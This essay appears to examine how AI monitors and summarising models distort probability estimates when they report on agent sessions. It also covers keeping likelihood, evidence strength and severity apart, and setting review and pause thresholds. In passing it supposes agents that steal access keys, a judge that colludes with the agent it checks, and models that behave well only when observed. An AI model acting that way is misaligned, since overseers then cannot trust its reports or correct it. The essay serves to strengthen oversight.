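Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. It also caused strange errors in small models. GPT-5.4-nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt.

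### From a number to a word and back

A model could match the human averages and still use the words inconsistently. To check this, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model to describe each number with a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number its phrase stood for. They ran both steps five times per number and averaged the gap between the original and returned numbers.

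A model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so an average error above 25 is a failure. Even a perfectly consistent model has some error, because it uses a limited set of values. If it returns k evenly spaced values, each one covers a range 100/k points wide. A random number in that range is on average a quarter of the width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k.

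| Model | Different values returned (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four models failed. The researchers tested whether these models' answers carried any information by shuffling each model's returned numbers 5,000 times and counting how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. For Mistral-7B this happened in about 10% of shuffles, so its results could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano did better than chance, despite their large errors.

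All four are small models, which are tempting for routine summarising because they are cheap. The larger models do well, but even an average error of 4.5 points is more than half of a 7% estimate. The test also used numbers from the whole scale, so only about three in 30 would fall below 10%, where most of a monitor's estimates lie.

Word choice varied too. When Gemma 4 8B was given the same number five times, it used about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one. An overseer who sees "unlikely" for one session and "doubtful" for another may assume that the monitor gave the two sessions different probabilities.

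### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and colleagues gave the models isolated words. In a real report, the phrase is attached to a claim that the model may itself judge true or false. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether that judgment changes how a model interprets the phrase. They gave ten models sentences in which a named speaker described something with one of 14 expressions, such as "likely" or "doubtful". The models had to say how probable the speaker thought it was, regardless of their own estimate.

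When the claims were impossible to check, such as how many pets somebody's boss has, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than a typical person did. With general-knowledge claims, six of the best models rated the same probability phrases an average of 7 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. In a second set of 400 claims, nine of the ten models again showed a clear gap of 6 to 17 points.

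The same thing happened when the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". Its headline for the passage about human activity causing climate change said that scientists "conclude" this, while its headline for the one about vaccines causing autism said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". ChatGPT was right about the science, but a reader would wrongly infer that the scientists in the climate passage had been more confident than those in the vaccine passage.

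It is unclear whether newer models still do this. The closest test is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had newer models rewrite scientific findings and checked whether the models strengthened claims they agreed with and weakened ones they didn't. It found almost no relationship (a correlation of about −0.1). This is mildly reassuring, but rewriting a sentence is a different task from estimating a speaker's confidence, so someone would have to repeat the 2024 experiment on current models to settle the question. If a summarising model can see the agent's log, its own assessment of the session may still affect how it reports the monitor's estimate.

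### Choosing a word for the model's own confidence

When a model answers a question, it has to choose any hedging words without being given a probability to translate. Often it doesn't hedge at all. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

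When models do hedge, their words may not mean what people would expect. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions using phrases from a list and checked the answers. They then gave each phrase the probability that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct, using the logarithmic score. If an answer contained several phrases, they averaged the values. They also pulled similarly worded phrases towards each other, because some were rare. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science exam questions, next to the average reading by people:

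| Phrase | GPT-4o, fitted to correctness | People |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

If the fitted values are taken literally, GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than its "very likely". But there is little reason to trust the exact values, which come from one older model and one set of questions. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value, probably because GPT-4o seldom used them. The 0% for "likely" can hardly be a stable meaning either. Still, the broader problem also appeared on school mathematics, where interpreting GPT-4o's phrases as people would separated right answers from wrong ones worse than random guessing (an AUROC of 0.41). Using the fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

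One possible fix is to compile a dictionary of what each phrase means when a particular model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such a dictionary would be reliable, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They sampled repeated answers from each model and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict it. They then defined a phrase's meaning for that model as the model's average confidence across all sentences containing the phrase.

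The dictionaries worked moderately well on similar questions and worse on new kinds. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 11 points to 26. The models also used different phrases at similar levels of confidence. Most models' rankings of the phrases looked consistent across tasks largely because they included sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once the researchers removed those sentences. A reader could therefore learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedged, but very little from which hedge it used. A company that worked out what its monitor's "likely" means on coding sessions couldn't safely apply the result to customer-service chats.

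### Training a model to hedge accurately

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose words that match their confidence. The training doesn't need correct answers, because the words should match the model's confidence whether or not that confidence is justified.

1. The model answers each of about 5,650 trivia questions ten times.
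2. For each answer, software calculates the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence.
3. A fixed table turns the confidence into a hedge.
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer. In a simpler version, software adds a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
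| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

To test the result, the researchers had GPT-5 rate how confident each answer sounded and compared these ratings with the model's measured confidence. Their score is 1 minus the average gap, weighting each confidence level equally. A perfect match scores 1, and words unrelated to confidence score 0.5. The three models they tested started at 0.52 or 0.53. Instructing the models to express uncertainty raised the score to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training with hedges worked into the answers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. The gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

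So models can learn to hedge in line with their confidence, at least on short factual questions. But the table would be dangerous in a monitor. It turns a 7% chance of a stolen key into "impossible" and a 20% chance into "almost impossible", a phrase people read as about 8%, according to the averages Duan and colleagues compiled. One trained model attached "impossible" to about a third of its answers. GPT-5 judged the models' answers by the same table, so a high score doesn't show that human readers would understand them.

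A different list of hedges scored slightly better than the original (0.80 versus 0.78), so a company could probably train a monitor to use the company's own scale. But it may have little reason to, because a version that predicted the confidence as a number did at least as well as the hedged versions on all three sets of questions.

### A 20% chance passes through a summary

Suppose the access-key monitor reports to a manager through a summarising model, and both models use the US intelligence scale.

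1. The monitor computes a 20% chance that the agent copied the key. "Unlikely" starts at 20% on the scale, so it writes "unlikely".
2. The summarising model sees a log that otherwise looks like routine maintenance, and it treats "unlikely" as about 12%.
3. On the same scale, 12% is "very unlikely", so the summary uses that phrase.
4. The manager reads "very unlikely" as 8%, the average for people.
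5. Replacing the key takes 60 minutes, and a theft that nobody deals with costs 600. At 8% the expected loss is 48 minutes, so the manager leaves the key alone. At the original 20% it is 120 minutes, and replacing the key would have saved an hour on average.

The 12% is invented, but the size of the shift is within the range of gaps Belem and colleagues found in 2024. In step 2, a real summarising model would probably reword the sentence without producing a number, and the 2026 rewriting study shows how often such rewording changes the meaning.

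In that study, five models paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. Its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical person's were. The certainty changed in 24% to 38% of cases, and four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it. Larger models still changed the certainty of some sentences, 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.4. The errors can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

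When models rewrote whole medical reports, the rate was only 2% to 5% of sentences, though the researchers haven't checked that measure as thoroughly against human judgment. A short summary of many monitoring reports probably falls between the two.

Making a monitor's report sound more certain can raise or lower the probability it conveys. "The agent may have copied the key" can become "the agent copied the key", while "it is unlikely that the agent copied the key" can become "the agent did not copy the key". Two reports of the same 20% probability could therefore become opposite claims.

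Telling a model to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty helps only partly. With these instructions, 40% of its paraphrases of scientific findings changed the certainty, down from 51% without them. The instructions also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

### Pass the number along and add the word last

The simplest remedy is to store the monitor's 20% in a separate field that no later model can edit. The summarising model can shorten the description of what happened, and the software inserts the number when it displays the summary. If the company also wants a word, the software can look it up in a fixed table at that point. The manager would see "unlikely (20%)" however many models had handled the report. If the company later changed its table, the stored probabilities would stay the same.

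The training pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes an editing prompt that gives a model each sentence with its confidence level and the phrases suited to each confidence range. The model can then smooth the prose without having to infer confidence from earlier hedges, but it still chooses the final wording.

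If the number has to appear in the summary's prose, a model could still miscopy it. Belem and colleagues studied changes in wording, so their results don't show how often this would happen. But software can compare "20%" in a summary with the 20% in the record and reject the summary if they differ. Checking "very unlikely" against "unlikely" is harder because someone first has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

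If an assessment has no number, such as a human reviewer's "probably harmless", the summary should quote the exact words and identify who wrote them. Converting "probably" to 70% would give the manager a number that the reviewer never chose.

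## Reporting likelihood, strength of evidence and severity separately

Even if the monitor's 7% estimate reaches the overseer unchanged, the overseer still doesn't know how strong the evidence is or how much harm would result if the claim were true. Many alerts combine likelihood, strength of evidence and severity into one label, such as "High".

### Three things "High" can mean

Two coins show the difference between likelihood and strength of evidence. Someone has tossed the first coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads. Nobody has tossed the second, which may be weighted towards either side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but the evidence for that estimate is much stronger for the first coin.

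If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first coin rises to 50.05%. The estimate for the second rises to 92%, if every possible weighting seemed equally plausible at the start. Both estimates began at the same likelihood but differed in strength of evidence, which is how good the basis for an estimate is, and therefore how far new information could move it.

Severity, the harm that follows if the claim is true, can vary independently of both. A monitor could reasonably mark any of these three made-up sessions "High":

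| Claim | Likelihood | Evidence | Harm if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a required test | 90% | No log; this agent usually skips it | A few minutes of work |
| The agent read a file outside its folder | 40% | Complete log, checked twice | An hour of work |
| The agent copied the customer database | 2% | Half the log is missing | Months of work |

The first is likely, the second is supported by strong evidence, and the third is severe. An overseer who sees only the label can't tell that someone needs to find the rest of the third session's log.

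A monitor should report the strength of its evidence in a separate field, even if its probability already accounts for weak evidence. A careful monitor with little to go on should stay close to the base rate, but the overseer can't tell from the probability alone that this is the reason for it. A monitor might report 1% because it read the whole session and found one slightly odd command, or because the log failed to load and 1% is the average for all sessions. Loading the log would be likely to change the estimate much only in the second case.

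### Confidence levels in the 2017 assessment of Russian interference

US intelligence agencies have separate vocabularies for likelihood and strength of evidence, but they don't always use both. In January 2017 the Director of National Intelligence published *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, which the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had written together. An annex printed a seven-step scale of likelihood, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". It then defined three levels of confidence:

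| Level | Official meaning, slightly condensed |
|---|---|
| High | The judgment rests on high-quality information from multiple sources. It might still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is credibly sourced and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. |
| Low | The information's credibility or plausibility is uncertain, it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or the sources are questionable. |

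The best-known judgments stated confidence levels but used no terms from the seven-step likelihood scale. The agencies assessed with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They also assessed that Putin and his government had aspired to improve Donald Trump's chances. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. Readers could not use the scale to find out how probable the agencies thought either claim was, because "we assess" suggests only that they thought it more likely than not.

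The NSA's "moderate" is therefore hard to interpret. By the official definitions, it means the NSA considered the sources weaker than the CIA did. But many readers would take it to mean that the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true, which may also have been the case. The definitions add to this confusion because they include the plausibility of the information, which is partly a matter of likelihood.

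The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, barred analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents puzzling statements such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", but a writer can still report likelihood and omit confidence, or the reverse. A monitor's software could prevent that by having a field for each and requiring a value in both.

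### What people do with a low-confidence forecast

People given both quantities may not use them well. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments with more than 900 members of the US public. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. They saw charts showing the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, with a band for the forecast's uncertainty. They had to choose whether to leave the circuit on or turn it off in case the wind exceeded 50 mph.

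They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents to turn the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on when the wind exceeded the limit. If p is the chance that the wind exceeds the limit, turning the circuit off earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving it on earns 5 − 15p cents. Turning it off is therefore better when p is above 35%.

In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. Some charts had a caption that gave the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and others had none. A caption of "low" made people more likely to turn the circuit off when the chance of strong wind was 25%, below the threshold, and less likely to when it was 50% or 75%, above the threshold. A caption of "high" changed little except at 95%, where it made people somewhat more likely to turn the circuit off.

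Low confidence seems to have made people less sure which action the forecast called for, mostly at probabilities where the choice was already difficult. It didn't simply make them cautious. It also moved them away from the better-paid choice each time, because the bonus depended on outcomes that followed the percentages in the charts.

Whether people were wrong to react to the low confidence depends on what the percentage means. If 25% already allows for the weakness of the evidence, reacting to the low confidence counts the same doubt twice. If the forecasters calculated 25% with a model they distrust, adjusting it is sensible, but the forecasters are better placed to do this than the reader. The participants weren't told how much to adjust, and Fygenson and colleagues treat the right amount as an open question. A monitor should make its own adjustment and tell the overseer that it has done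 so.

The other two experiments added a "medium" level and tried icons, colours, blur and transparency as alternatives to text. Low and high confidence had broadly the same effects as before. The effect of medium confidence was inconsistent, rarely differing from that of high confidence at the lower wind risks and only sometimes at the higher ones. The researchers suggest that a medium level may add clutter without clear benefit. This is a reason to be wary of the usual three levels for strength of evidence, though it comes from one task.

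Red, yellow and green worked about as well as text, but participants associated these colours strongly with danger. On a monitoring dashboard, readers could easily mistake a red mark meaning weak evidence for a sign of a severe violation. Text avoids this problem and can also specify what evidence is missing, as in "network log missing".

The participants were not experts, and in an earlier, similar experiment, people who run real grids tolerated much less risk. The participants also had only two choices, whereas an overseer can usually look for more information, and strength of evidence ought to matter most when that is possible.

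Two sessions might each have a 7% chance of containing a copied key. The monitor has read the complete log of the first, but the second is missing its network log, which would take one minute to fetch. That log has a 10% chance of showing a suspicious upload, which would raise the likelihood to 61%, and a 90% chance of not showing one, which would lower it to 1%, so the weighted average is still 7%.

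Opening either session straight away takes 10 minutes. For the second, the overseer can instead fetch the log, which takes 1 minute, and open the session only if there was an upload. Reading then adds 1 minute on average (10% of 10), and repairs from missed keys add an expected 5.4 minutes (90% × 1% × 600), for a total of 7.4 minutes. The overseer should therefore read the first session now and check the log for the second, even though the figure for both is 7%.

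### Disagreement among experts and ignorance in the judge

Fetching a log or asking another reviewer helps only if new information can reduce the uncertainty. An AI judge might give "violation" a 50% probability because it can't predict how experts would rule, or because it confidently predicts that they would split evenly. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) offers a way to separate these two cases.

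The method starts with the judge's prediction of how a group of experts would divide among the possible labels. A small statistical model, fitted to labels that experts have already given, estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. If the answer is five, the method adds the prediction to the real labels as though five more experts had answered:

estimated split = (trust × judge's prediction + expert labels so far) / (trust + number of expert labels)

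Here trust is the five. The uncertainty about what the next expert will answer then has two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

The first part would remain even if the judge knew exactly how the experts' answers were split. The second part is the judge's own ignorance about the group, which shrinks as labels accumulate. It is measured by how much the judge can expect to learn about the group from one more answer.

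For example, suppose the judge predicts an even split between "violation" and "no violation" on two sessions, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. No expert has seen the first session. For the second, 22 experts have said "violation" and 22 have said "no violation". The estimated split is still 50–50 for both, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit (the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Under the formula, ignorance accounts for 0.13 bits of that in the first session and only 0.015 in the second. One more expert's answer would therefore give the judge about nine times as much information in the first session as in the second, but a ranking by total uncertainty would place the two sessions equally.

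Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, because a die's true probabilities can be known exactly. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls, standing in for experts' answers, would turn out. Each estimate mostly tracked what it was meant to measure. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual spread of the die's rolls and −0.12 with the error in the predicted split. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.08 with the spread and 0.66 with the error. As more rolls came in, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement hardly changed.

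The dice also gave the judge's stated confidence an unusually clear test. The error here adds up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities, so it runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2:

| How much the description revealed | Average error | Stated confidence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| That the die was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the weighting | 0.34 | 59.1 |
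| Much more detail | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information and fairly unconfident when it was almost exactly right. With no information, it predicted equal chances for all three sides, perhaps because it assumed an ordinary fair die. A company that used the judge's confidence to measure strength of evidence would have sent the wrong cases to its experts. Lail's method received the level of detail in each description as an input, though, whereas a real monitor would have to estimate how familiar a session was.

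The test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90, but its error was three times what the limited number of human answers could explain. Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Choosing the pairs with the most ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the most total uncertainty. That is an 83% larger reduction for the same expert effort, but the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 1.7 to 11.9 units.

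A much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels, did about as well, removing 14.3 units. All the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so the uncertainty that labels could reduce depended mostly on how many labels each pair already had. The data therefore support sending experts the cases where labels can improve the judge, but they don't show that a company needs this method to find those cases.

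An overseer has to respond to the two parts differently. If the judge doesn't know enough, another expert's answer or a better log can help. If the experts disagree because the rule is unclear, for instance about whether copying an expired test key counts as a violation, collecting a hundred more answers will only give a more precise estimate of how they are split, and someone with authority over the rule has to clarify it.

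This distinction is less clear when there is a fact to discover. Ten experts may disagree about whether a key left the workspace because the log is ambiguous. More opinions wouldn't settle this, but a record from the receiving server might. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Lail's method treats the experts' split as the truth, so its "disagreement" means only the uncertainty that more labels can't remove. The method also doesn't protect against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals the trust depends on, which is a serious gap if the judge could be working with the agent it checks.

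### Severity levels in OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI has described a monitor for its internal coding agents that assigns a category for the kind of behaviour and a severity level for how serious it is. These labels help reviewers decide which alerts to look at first. Neither is a likelihood, so reviewers can't tell from them how often alerts at a given severity level are true.

Reporting likelihood separately from severity matters most at the top of the severity scale. Suppose reviewers confirm 3 of 100 alerts at the highest severity and 60 of 100 at a middle level. The highest-severity alerts may still deserve attention first, because the harm could be much larger. But a manager who reads "100 high-severity alerts this month" would greatly overestimate how often the agents did something seriously wrong.

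A severity level can also hide uncertainty about whether a violation occurred. When the evidence of a grave violation is inconclusive, a model may choose a middle level. The same level would then cover a probable minor breach and an improbable theft. Prompt writers can reduce this risk by requesting two separate judgments, how much harm would follow if the claim were true and how probable the claim is. Readers also tend to mix likelihood and severity, often taking the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

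For the access-key session, the monitor's report could have three short lines:

- Likelihood: 7% that the agent copied the key out of its workspace.
- Evidence: the network log is missing; fetching it takes a minute and could move the estimate to 1% or 61%.
- Severity if true: about 600 minutes of repair.

The middle line is the hardest to produce. A model that writes "could move to 61%" is making another forecast, which may be no better calibrated than the 7%. Software can at least check simple facts, such as whether the log is complete and how many similar sessions people have reviewed.

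### The same "low" on a different basis

Assessments of whole AI systems, which are read by executives, regulators and the public, also mix the three quantities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One of its main claims is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, which is a statement of likelihood. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", which combines likelihood with severity. Neither word indicates how strong the evidence for the claim is.

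Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each based on one line of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. In two of the narrower claims, Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely", and in the other two, "somewhat unlikely".

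How strong a case four modest reasons make together depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 16% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each is the probability someone starting from even odds would reach from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1%. If all four would fail for the same reason, such as a model having learned to behave well when observed, the probability might stay near 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader needs to know how the lines of evidence are related as well as the final likelihood phrase.

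The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August. This one-word change could mean that the company thinks catastrophe is more probable, or that it has less confidence in the evidence against it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August rating on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected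 a higher risk.

That last criticism concerns how much a reassuring result should lower the estimated chance of high risk. Suppose that chance is 20% before an assessment, and that the assessment comes out "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also comes out "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to 17%. If it comes out "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result reduces the chance to under 3%.

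How long the rating stays valid also depends on the basis for it. Limited capabilities are a good reason to think the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas effective safeguards might work for longer. If the review's "low" rating rests on limited capabilities, it might not hold for the next model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it required no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

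An earlier review separates likelihood from evidence even more clearly. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the rating but would probably have rejected it based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a survey of how people used the model, but the survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

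By November METR had much better access, including a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. A reader told only that the risk was low would not have learned that the models might have crossed the threshold.

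## Setting category boundaries from the decisions they serve

An overseer can leave a session alone, read it, or pause the agent. The downsides of each option determine the probabilities at which the best choice changes. If a company puts its category boundaries at those probabilities, the overseer will make the same decision from the label as from the exact number.

### From costs to thresholds

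An action threshold is the probability above which one action becomes better than another. In the access-key example, the threshold for reading a session was 1.7%, which is the cost of reading it divided by the harm that reading averts if the session contains a violation. If the cost were 1 unit and the averted harm were 50 units, the threshold would be 1/50, or 2%.

The overseer can also pause the agent while reading. Pausing costs 8 more units if the agent is innocent, because useful work stops, and averts 40 more if it isn't. If the probability of a violation is p, pausing is worthwhile when

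40p > 8(1 − p)

which puts the threshold at 8/48, or about 17%. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters. A company that can't put a price on harm can still decide how many innocent agents it would pause in order to stop one guilty agent sooner. An answer of five gives the same 17%.

The expected gain from each action is linear in the probability p, so the total gain from taking the same action on a group of sessions depends only on the number of sessions and their average probability. If every session in a category has a probability between 2% and 17%, the best action for each is to read it without pausing. The average is also in that range, so an overseer who sees only the category label chooses that action for all of them and loses nothing by not seeing the individual probabilities.

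If a threshold falls inside a category, the overseer will choose wrongly for the sessions on one side of it. The loss from each of those sessions grows with its distance from the threshold. On average, leaving a 3% session unread loses half a unit (50 × 0.03 − 1), and leaving a 12% session unread loses 5 units. Merging sessions at 50% and 95% into one category makes the Brier score worse but adds no loss for this overseer, because both call for a pause.

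### Sorting 100,000 sessions

In this invented case, the monitor is calibrated and every session is on the same side of both thresholds as its group's average.

| Sessions | Average probability | Expected violations | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97,000 | 0.01% | 9.7 | Log only |
| 2,500 | 1% | 25 | Log only |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | Read |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | Read and pause |
| 20 | 95% | 19 | Read and pause |

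Three categories are enough: 99,500 sessions to log, 400 to read, and 100 to read and pause. Reading the 500 sessions in the last two categories adds 500 units of loss and averts 4,950. Pausing 100 of them stops 41 innocent agents, which adds 328 units, and averts another 2,360. The net gain is 6,482 units, and showing the overseer the exact probabilities wouldn't increase it.

A single alert covering all 500 sessions would have a positive predictive value of about 20%. That is above the pause threshold, so an overseer who saw only "Alert" should pause all 500. Two alert levels would separate the 400 sessions at 10%, which is below the threshold, from the 100 at 59%, which is above it. The overseer could then pause only the 100. Pausing the other 400 as well would stop 360 innocent agents and reduce the net gain by 1,280 units, or about a fifth.

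About 35 of the 134 expected violations stay in the lowest category. That is acceptable because reading the 2,500 sessions at 1% would cost 2,500 units and avert only 1,250 units of harm. But the company shouldn't label the category "Safe" or "No violation", since it expects about 35 of the sessions in it to contain violations. "Logged, not read" would be accurate. If an automated second look cost 0.1 units and averted as much harm as a human reading, its threshold would be 0.2%, and the 2,500 sessions would be worth checking.

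The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If reading averted anywhere between 10 and 100 units, the threshold would fall between 1% and 10%, and the five groups would be sorted the same way. Real scores are less neatly clustered, so a different estimate would move some sessions to another category. The sessions closest to the threshold would move first, and choosing the wrong action for those sessions does the least harm.

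### The same thresholds on the US intelligence scale

Both thresholds fall inside categories of the US intelligence scale. "Almost no chance" covers 1–5%, so it includes sessions at 1%, which the overseer should leave unread, and sessions at 4%, which the overseer should read. "Very unlikely" covers 5–20%, so it includes sessions at 6% and 19%, though only those at 19% call for a pause. The other five phrases, from 20% upwards, all lead to the same action.

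The scale would still sort the five groups correctly if every session were at its group's average. But 2,500 sessions that average 1% could also be 2,000 at 0.5% and 500 at 3%. The scale's lowest phrase is "almost no chance", so all 2,500 would get that label, along with the 97,000 sessions at 0.01%. The category's average would be far below 2%, and the overseer would read none of the sessions in it. The 500 sessions at 3% contain 15 expected violations, and leaving them unread loses 250 units.

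The scale's boundaries are reasonable for intelligence reports, which go to many readers who face different decisions. A company could keep the scale's phrases and move the boundaries to 2% and 17%, but people who know the official scale would misread the phrases. Labels that name the action, such as "Read" and "Read and pause", avoid this problem.

### An overseer with different costs

A second overseer looks after a payment system, where reading a session with a violation averts 200 units instead of 50, so her threshold for reading is 1/200, or 0.5%. She would want to read the 2,500 sessions at 1%, spending 2,500 units to avert 5,000. But the first overseer's boundaries put these sessions in the lowest category with 97,000 that aren't worth reading. She can't tell the two groups apart by their label, and she would spend far more reading all 99,500 than she would avert.

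The company could add a boundary at 0.5%, which would work for these two overseers. But each new team or action could require another boundary, and every change in costs would move one. Keeping the number beside the label, as in "Log (1%)", is simpler. Overseers with the usual costs can follow the label, and an overseer with different costs can sort by the number and apply her own threshold. The number has to be precise enough for this, since rounding to whole percentages would show both 0.4% and 0.01% as 0%.

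### When reviewers run out of time

Under the three categories, the team would read 500 sessions. If it has time for only 200, it should read the 100 that also call for a pause, then 100 of the 400 with a 10% chance of containing a violation. The other 300 contain about 30 violations, and leaving them unread loses 1,200 units.

Reading one session now also takes time from another. The least valuable session the team still reads averts 5 units on average, so sessions that would avert less have to wait. This in effect raises the threshold for reading from 2% to 10%. Another reviewer would bring a net gain of 4 units for each extra session read.

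Ranking sessions by probability works only if they take equally long to read and the potential harm is the same. If a session has a 2% chance of containing a violation, and reading it would avert 600 units of harm if it does, then reading it averts 12 units on average. That is more than twice as much as reading an ordinary session with a 10% chance of a violation.

Reviewers may also become less careful as their workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. With that number set at 25, the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous actions through when sent 64% of an agent's actions, and 57% through when sent all of them. This result follows from the fatigue the simulation assumes, so it shows that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less, but not how often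 this happens with real people. Putting the most likely violations first would probably reduce the harm, because the reviewer would reach them before tiring.

### Letting a judge decide when it is confident

A company can also save reviewers' time by letting an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and sending people the rest. Choosing the confidence cut-off is hard because judges often overstate their confidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a small number of human-labelled cases to set the cut-off for a judge that picks the better of two answers. Their method guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people, such as matching the human majority at least 90% of the time.

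1. People label about 500 comparisons, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
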